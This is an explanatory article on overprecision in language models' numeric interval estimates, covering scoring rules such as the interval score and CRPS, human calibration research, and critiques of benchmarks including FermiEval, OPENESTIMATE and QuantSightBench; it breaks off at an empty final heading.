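# Overly narrow confidence intervals in language models' numeric estimates

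## What a 90% interval promises and how it is scored

Language models answer many questions about numbers that nobody in the conversation knows exactly, such as next year's inflation, the length of a river, or the days a repair will take. A careful answer gives a range and the chance that it contains the true value, such as "between 2% and 4%, with 90% confidence". When researchers check these ranges, they usually find that fewer contain the true value than the stated chance implies, because the ranges are too narrow for the errors the models make. Psychologists, who studied the same fault in people long before, call it overprecision.

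*Gauging Overprecision in LLMs* (Bahaj, Rahimi and colleagues, 2025) illustrates its method with a question about how many doses of the oral typhoid vaccine Ty21a doctors recommend. The prompt asks for a range that the model is 90% sure contains the answer. One response gives a range of 1 to 2, and another gives 3 to 6. The reference answer is 3, so the first range misses it and the second includes it as the lower bound.

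An interval is a lower and an upper bound for an unknown number, with a stated chance of containing it. The nominal level is the chance specified in the prompt, here 90%. Coverage, which psychologists call the "hit rate", is the share of intervals that contain the truth, and overprecision shows up as coverage below the nominal level. Sharpness is how narrow the intervals are. A quantile is the value below which a given share of a distribution lies. For example, if a forecaster sees a 5% chance of a value below 40, their 5% quantile is 40. A 90% interval usually runs from the 5% quantile to the 95% quantile, which leaves a 5% chance on each side. Researchers call such a range a confidence interval, a prediction interval or a credible interval. Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Overconfident*, use "confidence interval" but acknowledge that "credible interval" is the accurate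 term, because the range expresses a belief.

The miss on the vaccine question does not by itself show that the intervals are too narrow. A perfectly calibrated forecaster's 90% intervals miss one time in ten, and a forecaster who never missed would be giving ranges that are too wide. Detecting overly narrow intervals takes a set of questions, and a small set gives little evidence. On 20 questions, a forecaster whose long-run coverage is exactly 90% will still score 16 hits or fewer about 13% of the time. *QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) tests models on 1,000 questions. With that many independent questions, luck typically moves coverage by only about one percentage point, so it would not explain coverage of 80%.

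Coverage alone doesn't show whether intervals are useful. A range from minus infinity to plus infinity always contains the truth, as Qin and Andriushchenko note, but gives no information. A forecaster could reach exactly 90% coverage by giving extremely wide ranges on nine questions and a deliberately wrong one on the tenth. Researchers therefore also measure sharpness, or how narrow the intervals are. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) divides the width of each interval by the model's own point estimate so that ranges for populations and percentages can be compared. It treats narrower intervals as better only where coverage is adequate.

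### The interval score

Robert Winkler's interval score, published in 1972, puts both demands into one number. For an interval from L to U at nominal level 1 − α,

score = (U − L) + (2/α) × (distance by which the truth lies outside the interval).

The distance is zero when the truth lies inside the interval. A lower score is better, though some statisticians flip the sign so that higher is better. At the 90% level, α is 0.1, so each unit by which the interval misses the truth adds 20 points to the score. At the 99% level, each unit adds 200.

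Suppose the truth is 70. The 90% interval [40, 60] is 20 wide and misses by 10, so it scores 20 + 20 × 10 = 220. The interval [30, 80] is 50 wide and contains the truth, so it scores 50. A forecaster who knew enough to answer [65, 75] would score 10. *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (Bracher, Ray and colleagues, 2021) splits the score into three parts: the width, a penalty for truths below the lower bound, and a penalty for truths above the upper bound.

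The interval score is a proper scoring rule, which means that forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. Raising the upper bound of a 90% interval by one unit always adds one point for width, but removes 20 penalty points if the truth lies beyond the bound. Raising it therefore improves the expected score until the forecaster sees exactly a one in twenty chance that the truth is higher, which happens at the 95% quantile. The same reasoning puts the lower bound at the 5% quantile. Epstein and colleagues prove this with calculus for a logarithmic form of the score. If F(L) is the believed chance that the truth is below L, the expected score changes with the logarithm of L at the rate (2/α)F(L) − 1, which is zero where F(L) equals α/2. A forecaster whose beliefs are themselves too narrow will still score badly, even when reporting them faithfully.

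Researchers often take logarithms before scoring because the answers to a set of questions can differ by many orders of magnitude. In Epstein and colleagues' benchmark, one question asks how many pennies would cover the state of Pennsylvania (about 10¹³), and another asks for the force on a served tennis ball in newtons (about 10³). In raw units, a 10% miss on the pennies is an error of a trillion, so the tennis ball question would have almost no effect on the average score. With logarithms, the width depends on the ratio of U to L, and the miss depends on the ratio between the truth and the nearest endpoint. Using natural logarithms, the intervals [40, 60] and [30, 80] score about 3.49 and 0.98 for a truth of 70, and multiplying every number by a million leaves those scores unchanged.

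The score stays proper on logarithms because taking logarithms preserves the order of values, so the 5% quantile of the logarithm is the logarithm of the 5% quantile. Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2023) make this argument for any strictly order-preserving transformation in *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales*. They also show that errors on logarithms approximate percentage errors when forecast and truth are close. If the truth is 100, an estimate of 200 is twice as far off as an estimate of 50 in raw units, but the two are equally far off on logarithms because both are wrong by a factor of two. When Bosse and colleagues rescored European COVID-19 forecasts on logarithms, the ranking of the forecasting models changed. Logarithms require positive numbers, so for case counts they first added one to every value.

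An interval records only two points of what a forecaster believes. Two forecasters may both answer [30, 80] while one thinks 68 the likeliest value and the other 45, and with a truth of 70 the interval score cannot separate them. The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, can, because it grades the whole predicted distribution. *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) traces it to Matheson and Winkler in 1976. With F(x) now the predicted chance that the quantity is at most x, and y the truth,

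CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1{x ≥ y})² dx,

where the term in braces is 0 below the truth and 1 from the truth upwards. The score thus adds up, over all values, the squared gap between the prediction and what perfect hindsight would have predicted. For a forecast that consists of a single number it equals the plain absolute error, and it keeps the units of the data. Bracher and colleagues show that a weighted average of interval scores at many levels, together with the error of the median, comes close to it. The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub collected eleven intervals per forecast for this purpose, from the 10% to the 98% level.

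### From a shortfall in coverage to a width

If a model's 90% intervals contain the true value only 65% of the time, working out how much wider they should have been requires an assumption about the errors. Suppose the errors follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) centred on zero, so that the estimates lean neither high nor low. An interval that covers 90% of a normal distribution extends 1.645 standard deviations to each side of the mean, while one that covers 65% extends only 0.935. The ratio is 1.76, so the intervals should have been about 76% wider.

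The same 65% is a much worse result if the prompt asked for 99%, and Epstein and colleagues report an average of 65% at that level. A 99% interval extends 2.576 standard deviations to each side, so the factor becomes 2.76.

| Coverage found | Factor at nominal 90% | Factor at nominal 95% | Factor at nominal 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.28 | 1.53 | 2.01 |
| 65% | 1.76 | 2.10 | 2.76 |
| 50% | 2.44 | 2.91 | 3.82 |

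When the errors look normal only on a logarithmic scale, the factor multiplies the interval's logarithmic width, and the range grows faster than one might expect. A factor of 1.76 widens an interval of 100 to 1,000 to about 42 to about 2,400.

These factors are probably too small, because real errors often have fatter tails than the bell curve, with many small misses and a few enormous ones. Under the Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and fatter tails, the factors for 65% coverage rise from 1.76 to 2.19 at the 90% level and from 2.76 to 4.39 at the 99% level. The 99% factor is only a rough guide, because it depends heavily on rare events that a few hundred questions hardly sample.

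### Too narrow, or in the wrong place

The arithmetic also assumed that the estimates centre on the truth. An interval can miss because it is too narrow for the ordinary scatter of a forecaster's errors, or because it is in the wrong place. For example, a range from 2,000 to 9,000 is wide, but if the true value is 300, the range would still miss it after being widened by 76% on a log scale.

*Algorithmic Blindness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports an apparently extreme case. Eight models predicted how well various algorithms would perform, and the median model's ranges covered only 13.9% of the true values, even though the models' ranges were 8 to 27 times as wide as the algorithms' own confidence intervals. But an algorithm's confidence interval reflects the uncertainty in its measured result, which can be very small, so the models' ranges may still have been far too narrow for how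 little the models knew.

The side on which the misses fall helps to diagnose why coverage is poor. If nearly all the true values lie above the upper bounds, the forecaster's estimates are generally too low, and shifting every interval upwards will fix much of the coverage without widening any of them. The separate penalties for true values below and above the interval reveal this bias. But a forecaster may estimate too high on one question and too low on the next, for reasons particular to each. Those errors cancel on average, and the resulting misses look just like those from intervals that are too narrow.

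A 90% interval should contain the true value 90% of the time, so it has to allow for both random scatter and wrong assumptions. Suppose someone is estimating the cost of a building project in thousands of dollars. If her assumptions hold, the final cost will scatter around her estimate with a standard deviation of 10. Her assumptions may also be wrong, which adds a second error with a standard deviation of 15. If the two errors are independent, their combined standard deviation is √(10² + 15²), or about 18. A 90% interval that allows only for the scatter will contain the true cost about 64% of the time. She doesn't know which way her assumptions are wrong, so she can't correct the estimate and has to widen the interval instead.

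### What the measure found in people

The method of asking for ranges and counting how often they contain the true value comes from research on human judgement. Much of that research goes back to *A progress report on the training of probability assessors* (Alpert and Raiffa, 2013), which had circulated as a draft since 1969. The subjects, most of them students at Harvard Business School, stated quantiles for unknown quantities. One group gave the 1% and 99% quantiles. The true value should fall outside that range 2% of the time, but it did so 46% of the time. Asking for more extreme values increased coverage only slightly. A group that gave the 0.1% and 99.9% quantiles missed 40% of the time, and a group asked for "astonishingly low" and "astonishingly high" values missed 38% of the time.

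Alpert and Raiffa then tried training. Three new groups answered ten questions, received a detailed report on their results and a plea to move their extreme values further apart, and then answered ten more.

| | Truths inside the middle-half range (target 50%) | Truths outside the 98% range (target 2%) |
|---|---|---|
| Two groups pooled, before training | 33% | 39% |
| The same groups, after training | 44% | 23% |
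| Remaining group, before training | 36% | 21% |
| The same group, after training | 43% | 9% |

Training helped every group, but none came close to the 2% target. A single general instruction to widen the intervals would not have been enough either, because the error varied a good deal between questions and between people, according to a passage from the paper reproduced in the blog post *an idea for getting approximately calibrated 50 subjective probability ranges* (2025).

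Variation in interval width lowers coverage even when the average width is right. Suppose half of someone's 90% intervals are half as wide as they should be and the other half are one and a half times as wide. If errors are normally distributed, the narrow intervals contain the true value 59% of the time and the wide ones nearly 99%, for an average of 79%. Some apparent overprecision might therefore be inconsistency. Soll and Klayman (2004) separated the two and found that inconsistency contributes, but the main cause is that ranges are systematically too narrow, sometimes only 40% as wide as good calibration requires. Under the same normal assumption, a 90% interval that narrow contains the true value about 49% of the time. They also found large differences between subject areas and between ways of asking for the estimates.

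The way a question is asked can greatly affect how often the ranges miss. Seaver, von Winterfeldt and Edwards (1975) had some people state quantiles directly and others judge the chance that a quantity exceeded given values. The 98% ranges missed the true value 34% of the time when people stated quantiles and 5% of the time when they judged chances. Practice on one kind of question also seems to help. Weather forecasters whom Murphy and Winkler studied in the 1970s gave 75% ranges for the next day's high temperature, and in two experiments those ranges contained the actual high 73% and 79% of the time. Unlike the Harvard students, the forecasters had faced much the same question every working day and learned the answer a day later.

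In *The Trouble with Overconfidence* (2008), Moore and Healy summarize the usual finding that people's 90% intervals on questions such as the length of the Nile contain the right answer less than half the time. They distinguish three things that researchers had been calling overconfidence. Overprecision is excessive certainty about the accuracy of one's beliefs, overestimation is thinking one's performance was better than it was, and overplacement is thinking oneself better than others when one is not. According to Bahaj and colleagues, findings on overestimation and overplacement often conflict from study to study, while overprecision appears consistently. A person can also be overprecise without overestimating their performance, as when a student who got 80 in an exam is certain that her mark lies between 60 and 65.

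## Stated intervals on estimation questions

Epstein and colleagues gave language models much the same test that Alpert and Raiffa gave their students. Their benchmark, FermiEval, has 1,000 Fermi questions from the Science Olympiad, an American school competition. Fermi questions ask for a rough estimate of something few people have looked up, such as the weight of all the ants on Earth. The benchmark uses 500 questions to fit corrections to the models' intervals and the other 500 for testing. Every answer is a whole power of ten and is written as its exponent, so 3 stands for 1,000 and −1 for 0.1.

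The prompt lets the model reason briefly before giving two whole numbers, L and U, such that the range from 10^L to 10^U is a confidence interval at the chosen level. The two numbers may be the same if the model assigns at least that level of probability to a single power of ten. The reply must stay under 256 tokens, or roughly 200 words. Epstein and colleagues ran the questions at nominal levels of 90%, 95%, 99% and 99.8% on three small, cheap commercial models: OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and a Grok model from xAI. (The Grok model is given as Grok-3-mini in the paper's text but as Grok 4 Fast in its table of scores.) They also tested three open-weight models, which were also overconfident.

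On average, the three commercial models' 99% intervals contained the true value 65% of the time. The paper gives GPT-4o-mini's coverage at three confidence levels. The last column below shows the coverage expected if the model had widened its 90% intervals as much as a normal distribution requires.

| Nominal level | GPT-4o-mini's coverage | Coverage if the 90% intervals had stretched properly |
|---|---|---|
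| 90% | 63% | 63% |
| 95% | 59% | 71% |
| 99% | 64% | 84% |

In these results, coverage barely changes as the nominal level rises. With 500 questions, each figure typically varies by about two percentage points by chance, so the dip at 95% means little. A 99% interval should miss a tenth as often as a 90% interval, but GPT-4o-mini's missed about equally often. Asking it for 99% instead of 90% apparently produces much the same range. Epstein and colleagues explain the plateau with a theory in which a model draws on only part of its own distribution at a time. Alpert and Raiffa found a similar plateau in their subjects.

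The interval scores indicate roughly how far off the misses were. GPT-4o-mini's 90% intervals scored 27.9 on average, and at that level each power of ten between the interval and the answer adds 20 points. Even if the average interval were four powers of ten wide, the other 24 points would mean that the missed answers were, on average, more than three powers of ten outside their intervals. A few enormous misses may account for much of this distance, since FermiEval includes answers up to 10¹⁰⁰, so the typical miss could be much smaller.

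### How much the answer format and the key explain

Restricting answers to whole powers of ten should, if anything, raise coverage. Suppose a forecaster puts 80% on 10⁶ and 8% on each of its neighbours. Adding one neighbour brings the total to only 88%, so a 90% interval has to run from 10⁵ to 10⁷, which has a 96% chance of being right. But the format can create misses. Seven million is closest to 10⁷ on a logarithmic scale, but a model that writes it as 7 × 10⁶ may give the exponent 6 for both bounds.

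The answer key is a bigger worry, because its entries are rough estimates. It gives 10¹³ as the number of pennies needed to cover Pennsylvania. The state has an area of about 1.2 × 10¹¹ square metres and a penny about 2.9 × 10⁻⁴, so the answer should be about 4 × 10¹⁴. A model that gave the interval 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ would be right, but FermiEval would score it as a miss. Other entries are reasonable, such as the one for how many feet of wrapping would label enough soup cans to fill an Olympic pool. That takes about two million cans with about a foot of label each, which agrees with the key's 10⁶.

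Wrong answer keys could in principle produce the whole result, including coverage that barely rises with the stated confidence level. If a third of the keys were wildly wrong, a perfectly calibrated model would have 60% coverage at the 90% level and 66% at the 99% level, which is close to what GPT-4o-mini got. However, Epstein and colleagues also built intervals from GPT-4o-mini's next-token probabilities, and these contained the key's answer 85% to 90% of the time. This suggests that only about a tenth of the keys can be wildly wrong. Keys that are off by one or two powers of ten may be more common, since slightly wider intervals would contain them. The real shortfall in coverage is therefore probably somewhat smaller than the reported one, but still large.

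### Whole distributions for real-world statistics

In *OPENESTIMATE*, Renda, Ross and colleagues (2025) avoided rough answer keys by computing the answers from data. Their benchmark has 178 statistics: 74 from NHANES, an American health survey; 61 from PitchBook, a database of companies and their funding; and 43 from Glassdoor job listings. A few describe a whole dataset, but most are averages for subgroups that meet one to three randomly chosen conditions, such as the average weight of US adults who have diabetes and a blood mercury level within a given range. A model's training data probably includes a lot about diabetes and weight, but is unlikely to include that particular average.

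The model gives a whole distribution instead of two bounds. It chooses a normal distribution, a log-normal distribution (normal on a logarithmic scale) or a beta distribution (which lies between 0 and 1 and suits proportions), and gives the parameters, which determine an interval at any confidence level. For example, a log-normal distribution with a median of $30 and a spread of 0.5 on the logarithmic scale has a 95% interval from about $11 to about $82. The model has to enter this median as the natural logarithm of 30, or about 3.4, and the prompt includes a warning that entering 30 would put the median at 10 trillion dollars. The smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, got units wrong so often that Renda and colleagues left it out of most of the analysis.

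Renda and colleagues compared each model with a simple statistical baseline. For every question, they drew five records at random from the relevant subgroup, such as five patients or five companies, and estimated the average from those. They measured a model's accuracy by the distance between the mean of its distribution and the true value. OpenAI's o4-mini came closer than the five-record estimate on 74% of the health questions, 51% of the company questions and 37% of the job questions. Against 30 records, those shares were 38%, 51% and 9%. This is roughly what they mean when they say a model's distribution is worth about five samples. The distributions were more useful when combined with data. When the researchers updated o4-mini's distribution with the five records, the result beat the five-record baseline about 70% of the time in all three domains.

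To measure calibration, they used the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which evaluates the whole distribution, and divided each model's score by the baseline's. A ratio of 1 means the model did as well as the five-record baseline, and higher ratios are worse.

| Model | Glassdoor (jobs) | NHANES (health) | PitchBook (companies) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 2.42 | 1.17 | 1.01 |
| o3-mini | 3.17 | 1.35 | 0.99 |
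| Qwen3-235B | 2.50 | 1.65 | 1.04 |
| GPT-4o | 3.31 | 1.86 | 1.10 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.56 | 2.76 | 1.13 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.56 | 19.17 | 2.74 |

These ratios are a poor guide to overprecision. By this measure, the models do worst on jobs, where Renda and colleagues found them underconfident, and best on companies, where they were clearly overconfident. This is probably because of the baseline. Five salaries give a fair idea of average pay, but five companies give little information about average funding, because a few heavily funded ones can dominate the average.

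The number of standard deviations between the true value and the model's estimate is a better measure of whether the distributions were wide enough. In a normal distribution, 80% of values lie within 1.28 standard deviations of the mean. On company questions, even the best models had 80% of true values only within three standard deviations, so their distributions should have been about 2.3 times as wide. On health and job questions, the best models had more than 80% within two standard deviations, compared with 95% in a normal distribution. For every model family, more than a quarter of the true values fell in the lowest quarter of the predicted distribution, so some of the error came from estimates that tended to be too high. On company questions, too many true values also fell in the highest quarter, which shifting the distributions can't fix.

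Distributions that are too narrow might still be useful to a user if the wider ones indicated less reliable estimates. Wider distributions did indicate less reliable estimates for health, but not consistently for companies or jobs.

Renda and colleagues also compared three ways of asking o4-mini and GPT-4o for estimates. They asked for the distribution's parameters directly, for five quantiles from 5% to 95%, or for a mean and a standard deviation. They varied the system prompt, o4-mini's reasoning effort and GPT-4o's temperature (the randomness of its sampling) as well. None of these changes made a consequential difference. This may not contradict the large effect that Seaver, von Winterfeldt and Edwards found in people, because their successful method, which had people judge chances for given values, was not among the three.

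### Newer models

*Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* tested eleven models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which are much more capable than those in FermiEval. The models answered up to 400 questions about population statistics, again partly from NHANES and Glassdoor, giving a best estimate and a 95% interval for each. Coverage ranged from 9% to 44% across models. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 42.6%, GPT-5.2 20.0% and the small Claude Haiku 4.5 only 9.5%. More reasoning effort did not significantly change coverage. Several models declined to answer a fifth or more of the questions. If the questions they declined were harder, as the researchers suspect, coverage would have been lower on the full set.

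Some of these intervals were in the wrong place. On NHANES questions about percentages, the models' median estimate was 18.0%, while the median true value was 40.3%.

The wording may also have made the intervals narrower. One sample question asks what percentage of Germans are extremely high in conscientiousness, with a "95% confidence interval". In survey reports, that phrase usually refers to sampling error. If 18% of 500 respondents qualify, the sampling interval extends about 3.4 percentage points to each side, regardless of how much the person quoting it knows about Germans. A model that imitates such reports will give intervals about that narrow. The OPENESTIMATE prompts instead ask explicitly for uncertainty about the true population value. The best models there, although older, had over 80% coverage on NHANES and Glassdoor with intervals of two standard deviations to each side, which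 are roughly 95% intervals. The two studies also used different questions, and neither compared the two wordings, so it is hard to say how much of the gap the wording explains.

In *Algorithmic Blindness in Large Language Models*, Claude Opus 4.6's ranges contained an algorithm's true average score 39.4% of the time, compared with 15.4% for GPT-5.2 and 13.0% for Gemini 3 Pro. This is weaker evidence of overprecision because only one of the three prompts specified a coverage level (95% of typical outcomes), and the researchers averaged the ranges from all three. They also found that randomly drawn ranges had 36.5% coverage, better than seven of the eight models. But two random points between 0 and 1 are a third apart on average, so the random ranges may have done well only because they were wide.

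### Fixing the range and asking for the chance

In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) set the width of the interval and asked models for their confidence, rather than the reverse. In their LifeEval test, a model is given a person's sex and current age, guesses their age at death, and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. American life tables provide the actual probability, so scoring doesn't rely on an approximate answer key.

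For a range of one year to each side, the eleven models gave an average chance of 34.2%, when the actual chance was 9.6%. For 20 years to each side, they gave 80.5%, when it was 92.0%. The stated chances therefore rose too little as the range widened, by 46 percentage points when the actual chance rose by 82. If the models' beliefs about lifespans were simply too narrow, the stated chances should be too high for every range. FermiEval found a similar insensitivity when models gave intervals for a set confidence level, since raising the nominal level hardly affected coverage.

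The five reasoning models, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, did far better than the six ordinary chat models. They stated an average chance of 53.5% when the actual figure was 54.2%, while the chat models stated 66.5% when it was 52.8%. Claude Haiku 3 averaged about 80% and hardly varied its answer with the difficulty of the question. Lifespans are a favourable case, though, because the life tables are public and the models may have learned them. Most of the uncertainty therefore comes from the randomness of death, and little from gaps in the models' knowledge, which FermiEval and OPENESTIMATE mostly test.

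### People and models on the same questions

There appears to be no published study in which people and language models gave intervals at a stated confidence level for the same estimation questions and were scored against known answers. Comparing GPT-4o-mini's coverage with that of Alpert and Raiffa's subjects would prove little, because coverage depends so much on the questions.

Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, compared models' and experts' ranges for the same quantities. They repeated a 2019 study in which experts gave 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles for how much melting ice sheets will raise sea level, but used panels of GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 playing various specialists. For 2050 under strong warming, both models' medians were about 65 millimetres, against 120 for the human panel. All three panels gave wider ranges for later years and stronger warming. Nobody knows the true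 values yet, so the comparison cannot show whose ranges are too narrow. Lorenz and Fritz also had models predict AI agents' scores on cybersecurity tests, where the results are known. The models' "plausibility ranges" contained the true score 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the test. Lorenz and Fritz warn against reading these ranges as calibrated confidence intervals, and they had no human panel for this task.

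A study described in Carnegie Mellon University's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* gave people and four chatbots the same tasks, such as predicting Academy Award winners and guessing what a drawing was meant to show. Both groups were overconfident. However, the researchers asked participants how well they thought they had done, which measures overestimation but does not show how wide their ranges for an unknown number would be.

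Moore (2026), in *Overconfidence in people and LLMs*, announced a study that may allow a more direct comparison. It asks for a whole distribution of beliefs and measures its spread with the mean absolute deviation. Moore counts a stated distribution as overprecise if it is less spread out than the true one. The method would measure width separately from location, which coverage cannot do. The results do not seem to be public yet.

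## Stated intervals on future quantities

Questions about the future avoid one weakness of estimation questions, because the answer becomes known only later and a model cannot have memorised it. They also add uncertainty that no amount of knowledge removes. QuantSightBench is the main test of stated intervals on such questions. Qin and Andriushchenko built it by using an automated pipeline to turn news articles into 1,000 questions with numeric answers, which resolved between September 2025 and January 2026. About a quarter of the questions concern business, finance and technology, nearly a fifth concern politics, and the rest range from transport and crime to sport and education.

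The test covered eleven models, all with stated training cutoffs before September 2025, and used three settings. In the first, the model received only the question. In the second, it also received a short background note. In the third, it could search about 320,000 news articles from January to August 2025 before answering, with no limit on the number of searches. The search prompt instructed the model to give a lower bound, a median and an upper bound, and to use wide intervals if it found no relevant articles.

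No model reached 90% coverage. The table gives search-setting results for eight of the eleven models. The last column converts coverage to width using the earlier method, which assumes normally distributed errors centred on the truth.

| Model | Coverage at nominal 90% | Widening needed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.1% | 1.31 times |
| Grok 4 | 76.4% | 1.39 times |
| GPT-5.4 | 75.3% | 1.42 times |
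| GPT-5.1 | 74.6% | 1.44 times |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.6% | 1.47 times |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68.0% | 1.65 times |
| GLM-4.7 | 62.7% | 1.85 times |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 61.5% | 1.89 times |

These factors are probably too low, because the misses were large. GPT-5.4's average interval score, computed on logarithms, was 7.32. At the 90% level, a miss adds 20 points for each logarithmic unit between the value and the nearest bound. If the logarithms were natural and the typical interval's upper bound was twice its lower bound, the values outside the model's intervals were on average almost a factor of four beyond the nearest bound. If the errors had followed the bell curve, the average miss would have been about 16%.

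A few enormous misses could produce that average, and unit errors are one likely cause. One sample question asks how much rich countries have promised to give poorer ones each year for climate projects, and the answer key lists 300, meaning $300 billion. A model that answered 300,000,000,000 would miss by a factor of a billion. The penalty would be 414 points on that question, or 0.4 points on the average over 1,000 questions. *AI Forecasting in 2026*, a summary of analyses by the forecasting platform Metaculus, mentions a bot that lost 80 points on a single question because of a units bug. Coverage is less sensitive to such errors, since it counts a miss by a factor of a billion the same as a near miss, so it is the safer figure for comparing models here. Qin and Andriushchenko propose using the score as a training reward, but it would first need some protection against unit errors.

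### What moved coverage

Background notes generally improved coverage over the bare question. Search helped most with weaker open-weight models such as GLM-4.7 and DeepSeek v3.2, which suggests that they had lacked information. It is unclear whether search helped some stronger models. GPT-5.1's intervals covered 74.6% of the answers with search and 76.0% to 78.4% with only the background note, depending on how much it reasoned. Claude Sonnet 4.5's covered 68.0% with search and 69.9% to 72.7% without search. The differences are small, but the retrieved articles may have narrowed these models' intervals by more than they improved the estimates.

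The number of search rounds had a clearer relationship with coverage. When models answered after one round, their intervals contained the truth about 86% of the time, but after five rounds only 65% of the time. Qin and Andriushchenko think that models searched longer on harder questions, which seems more likely than that the searching itself lowered coverage. But if a model is still searching after four rounds, the question is probably hard. If models widened their intervals enough in response, coverage would stay near 90% however long they searched. Most of the overprecision therefore seems to occur on questions that models could recognise as hard from the length of their own searches.

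For reasoning effort, the researchers used the setting with background notes and no search.

| Model | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 77.1% | 78.4% | 76.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 65.4% | 69.7% | 72.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.9% | 71.4% | 72.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63.1% | not available | 65.0% |

Opus 4.5's coverage rose by seven points, and its interval score improved from 7.45 to 6.74. The other changes are hard to distinguish from chance, which typically shifts a percentage based on 1,000 questions by about 1.4 points. The chance variation could be larger here because some forecasts must be missing. Opus 4.5's coverage at low effort was 65.36%, which is impossible with 1,000 scored answers, and the paper doesn't report how many were scored. Even at high effort, all four models' coverage was at least 14 points below the target.

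GPT-5.1, Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro gave wider intervals when asked for a higher confidence level. But each model's coverage was below the requested level at 80%, 90% and 95%, and the gap was larger at the higher levels. This is milder than the plateau in FermiEval, where GPT-4o-mini's coverage stayed around 60% regardless of the requested level.

Qin and Andriushchenko also report that the interval scores of Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1 improved as the confidence level rose, which they attribute to wider intervals avoiding penalties. This would be surprising if they scored each level by its own formula. The penalty per unit of a miss is 10 at the 80% level and 40 at the 95% level, so the total distance of the misses would have to fall by more than three quarters for the score to improve. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster with normal errors would score about a third worse at 95% than at 80%.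 The improvement is easier to explain if they applied the same penalty at every level, in which case it shows only that the narrower intervals were too narrow.

Models often give ranges without a stated probability of containing the true value. Asked for Montreal's population in 2027, GPT-5.1 added a "plausible range" of about 4.52 to 4.96 million. To test how often such ranges are right, the researchers removed the 90% figure from the search prompt. Coverage fell from 75.3% to 68.2% for GPT-5.4 and from 73.6% to 67.0% for Opus 4.6.

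A range with no stated confidence level can't be overprecise in the strict sense, because there is no level to compare its coverage with. Under the normal assumption, specifying a 90% level made the intervals only about 15% wider, while a full correction required about 65% for GPT-5.4 and 69% for Opus 4.6. A reader who takes an unlabelled "plausible range" from one of these models as nearly certain to contain the answer will be wrong roughly a third of the time.

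Coverage also depended on the size of the quantity. When the answer was between 1 and 10, most models' intervals contained it more than 80% of the time. When it was above 100,000, most models' intervals contained it less than 65% of the time, and several models' intervals did so less than half the time. Qin and Andriushchenko conclude that models have trouble with scale. Unit errors would fit that explanation, since large sums are stated in thousands, millions and billions.

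But sorting questions by their true answers exaggerates the pattern. Quantities that turn out much larger than expected go into the higher groups, and these are the ones that intervals tend to miss, so even a calibrated forecaster would have lower coverage among the largest outcomes. The same would happen among unexpectedly small outcomes, and the interval scores did get worse at both ends. This effect probably doesn't explain the whole pattern, because coverage also declined through the middle groups, but sorting by the model's own median would have been fairer.

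### Wide intervals that miss

Claude Sonnet 4.5 had 68.0% coverage and a relatively poor interval score. Qin and Andriushchenko read this as a sign that its intervals were wide and still missed many answers, which can happen when intervals are in the wrong place.

The score by itself is weak evidence for this reading. With background notes and high reasoning effort, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 had almost the same coverage (72.7% and 72.6%), but Sonnet scored 7.80 and Opus 6.74. Wider intervals could explain the difference only if the ratio of Sonnet's upper to lower bound was typically almost three times that of Opus. More distant misses could explain it much more easily, since they would only need to be about 20% further out. The two explanations would need different remedies, and reporting the width and the penalties separately would show which is right.

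### How far the questions and the analysis can be trusted

The researchers meant to keep only questions whose answers depended on uncertain future events, but two of the paper's three sample questions do not seem to qualify. One concerns the climate sum of $300 billion a year, which dates from the United Nations summit in Baku in November 2024. Another asks how many deaths authorities had confirmed by October 2025 in the June 2025 crash of Air India Flight 171. The official toll had reached 260, the answer in the key, by July. A model with access to news up to August could look up both answers. The third question, about the shortfall in the world's silver supply in 2025, is closer to a real forecast.

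Three examples are too few to show how common such questions are among the 1,000. These questions should usually raise coverage, because a narrow interval around a known number will contain it. If a fifth of the questions were of this kind and Gemini 3.1 Pro's intervals contained the answers to all of them, its coverage on the remaining questions would be about 74%, compared with 79% overall.

Errors in the answer key, by contrast, would lower a model's score. If about 12% of the answers were wrong, a perfectly calibrated model would score about 79%, the same as Gemini 3.1 Pro. An automated pipeline could conceivably make that many mistakes. But nearly a third of the answers would have to be wrong to explain DeepSeek v3.2's 61.5%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro could hardly have reached 79% if they were. So at least for the weaker models, most of the shortfall comes from intervals that are too narrow.

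There is a separate problem with the evidence that models widen their intervals when they are less accurate. Qin and Andriushchenko compared each interval's width with the distance between its midpoint and the true value, after dividing both by the true value. They found a positive relationship for every model and took this to mean that the models have some sense of which questions are hard.

Dividing both numbers by the same quantity can create that relationship even when the original numbers are unrelated. For example, a model that answers every question with the range 50 to 150 always gives an interval with a width of 100 and a midpoint of 100.

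| True value | Width ÷ truth | Error ÷ truth |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0 |
| 50 | 2 | 1 |
| 20 | 5 | 4 |
| 10 | 10 | 9 |

The relative width rises with the relative error, although the model never adjusted anything, because both are divided by the truth. The relationship reverses for truths above 100, but the values there are small and questions with low truths dominate the plot. A sounder test would avoid the shared divisor by measuring width as the ratio of the upper to the lower bound and error as the ratio between estimate and truth. The models may well have some sense of difficulty, since they searched longer on questions they missed more often, but this analysis can't establish that.

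### Share prices within a day

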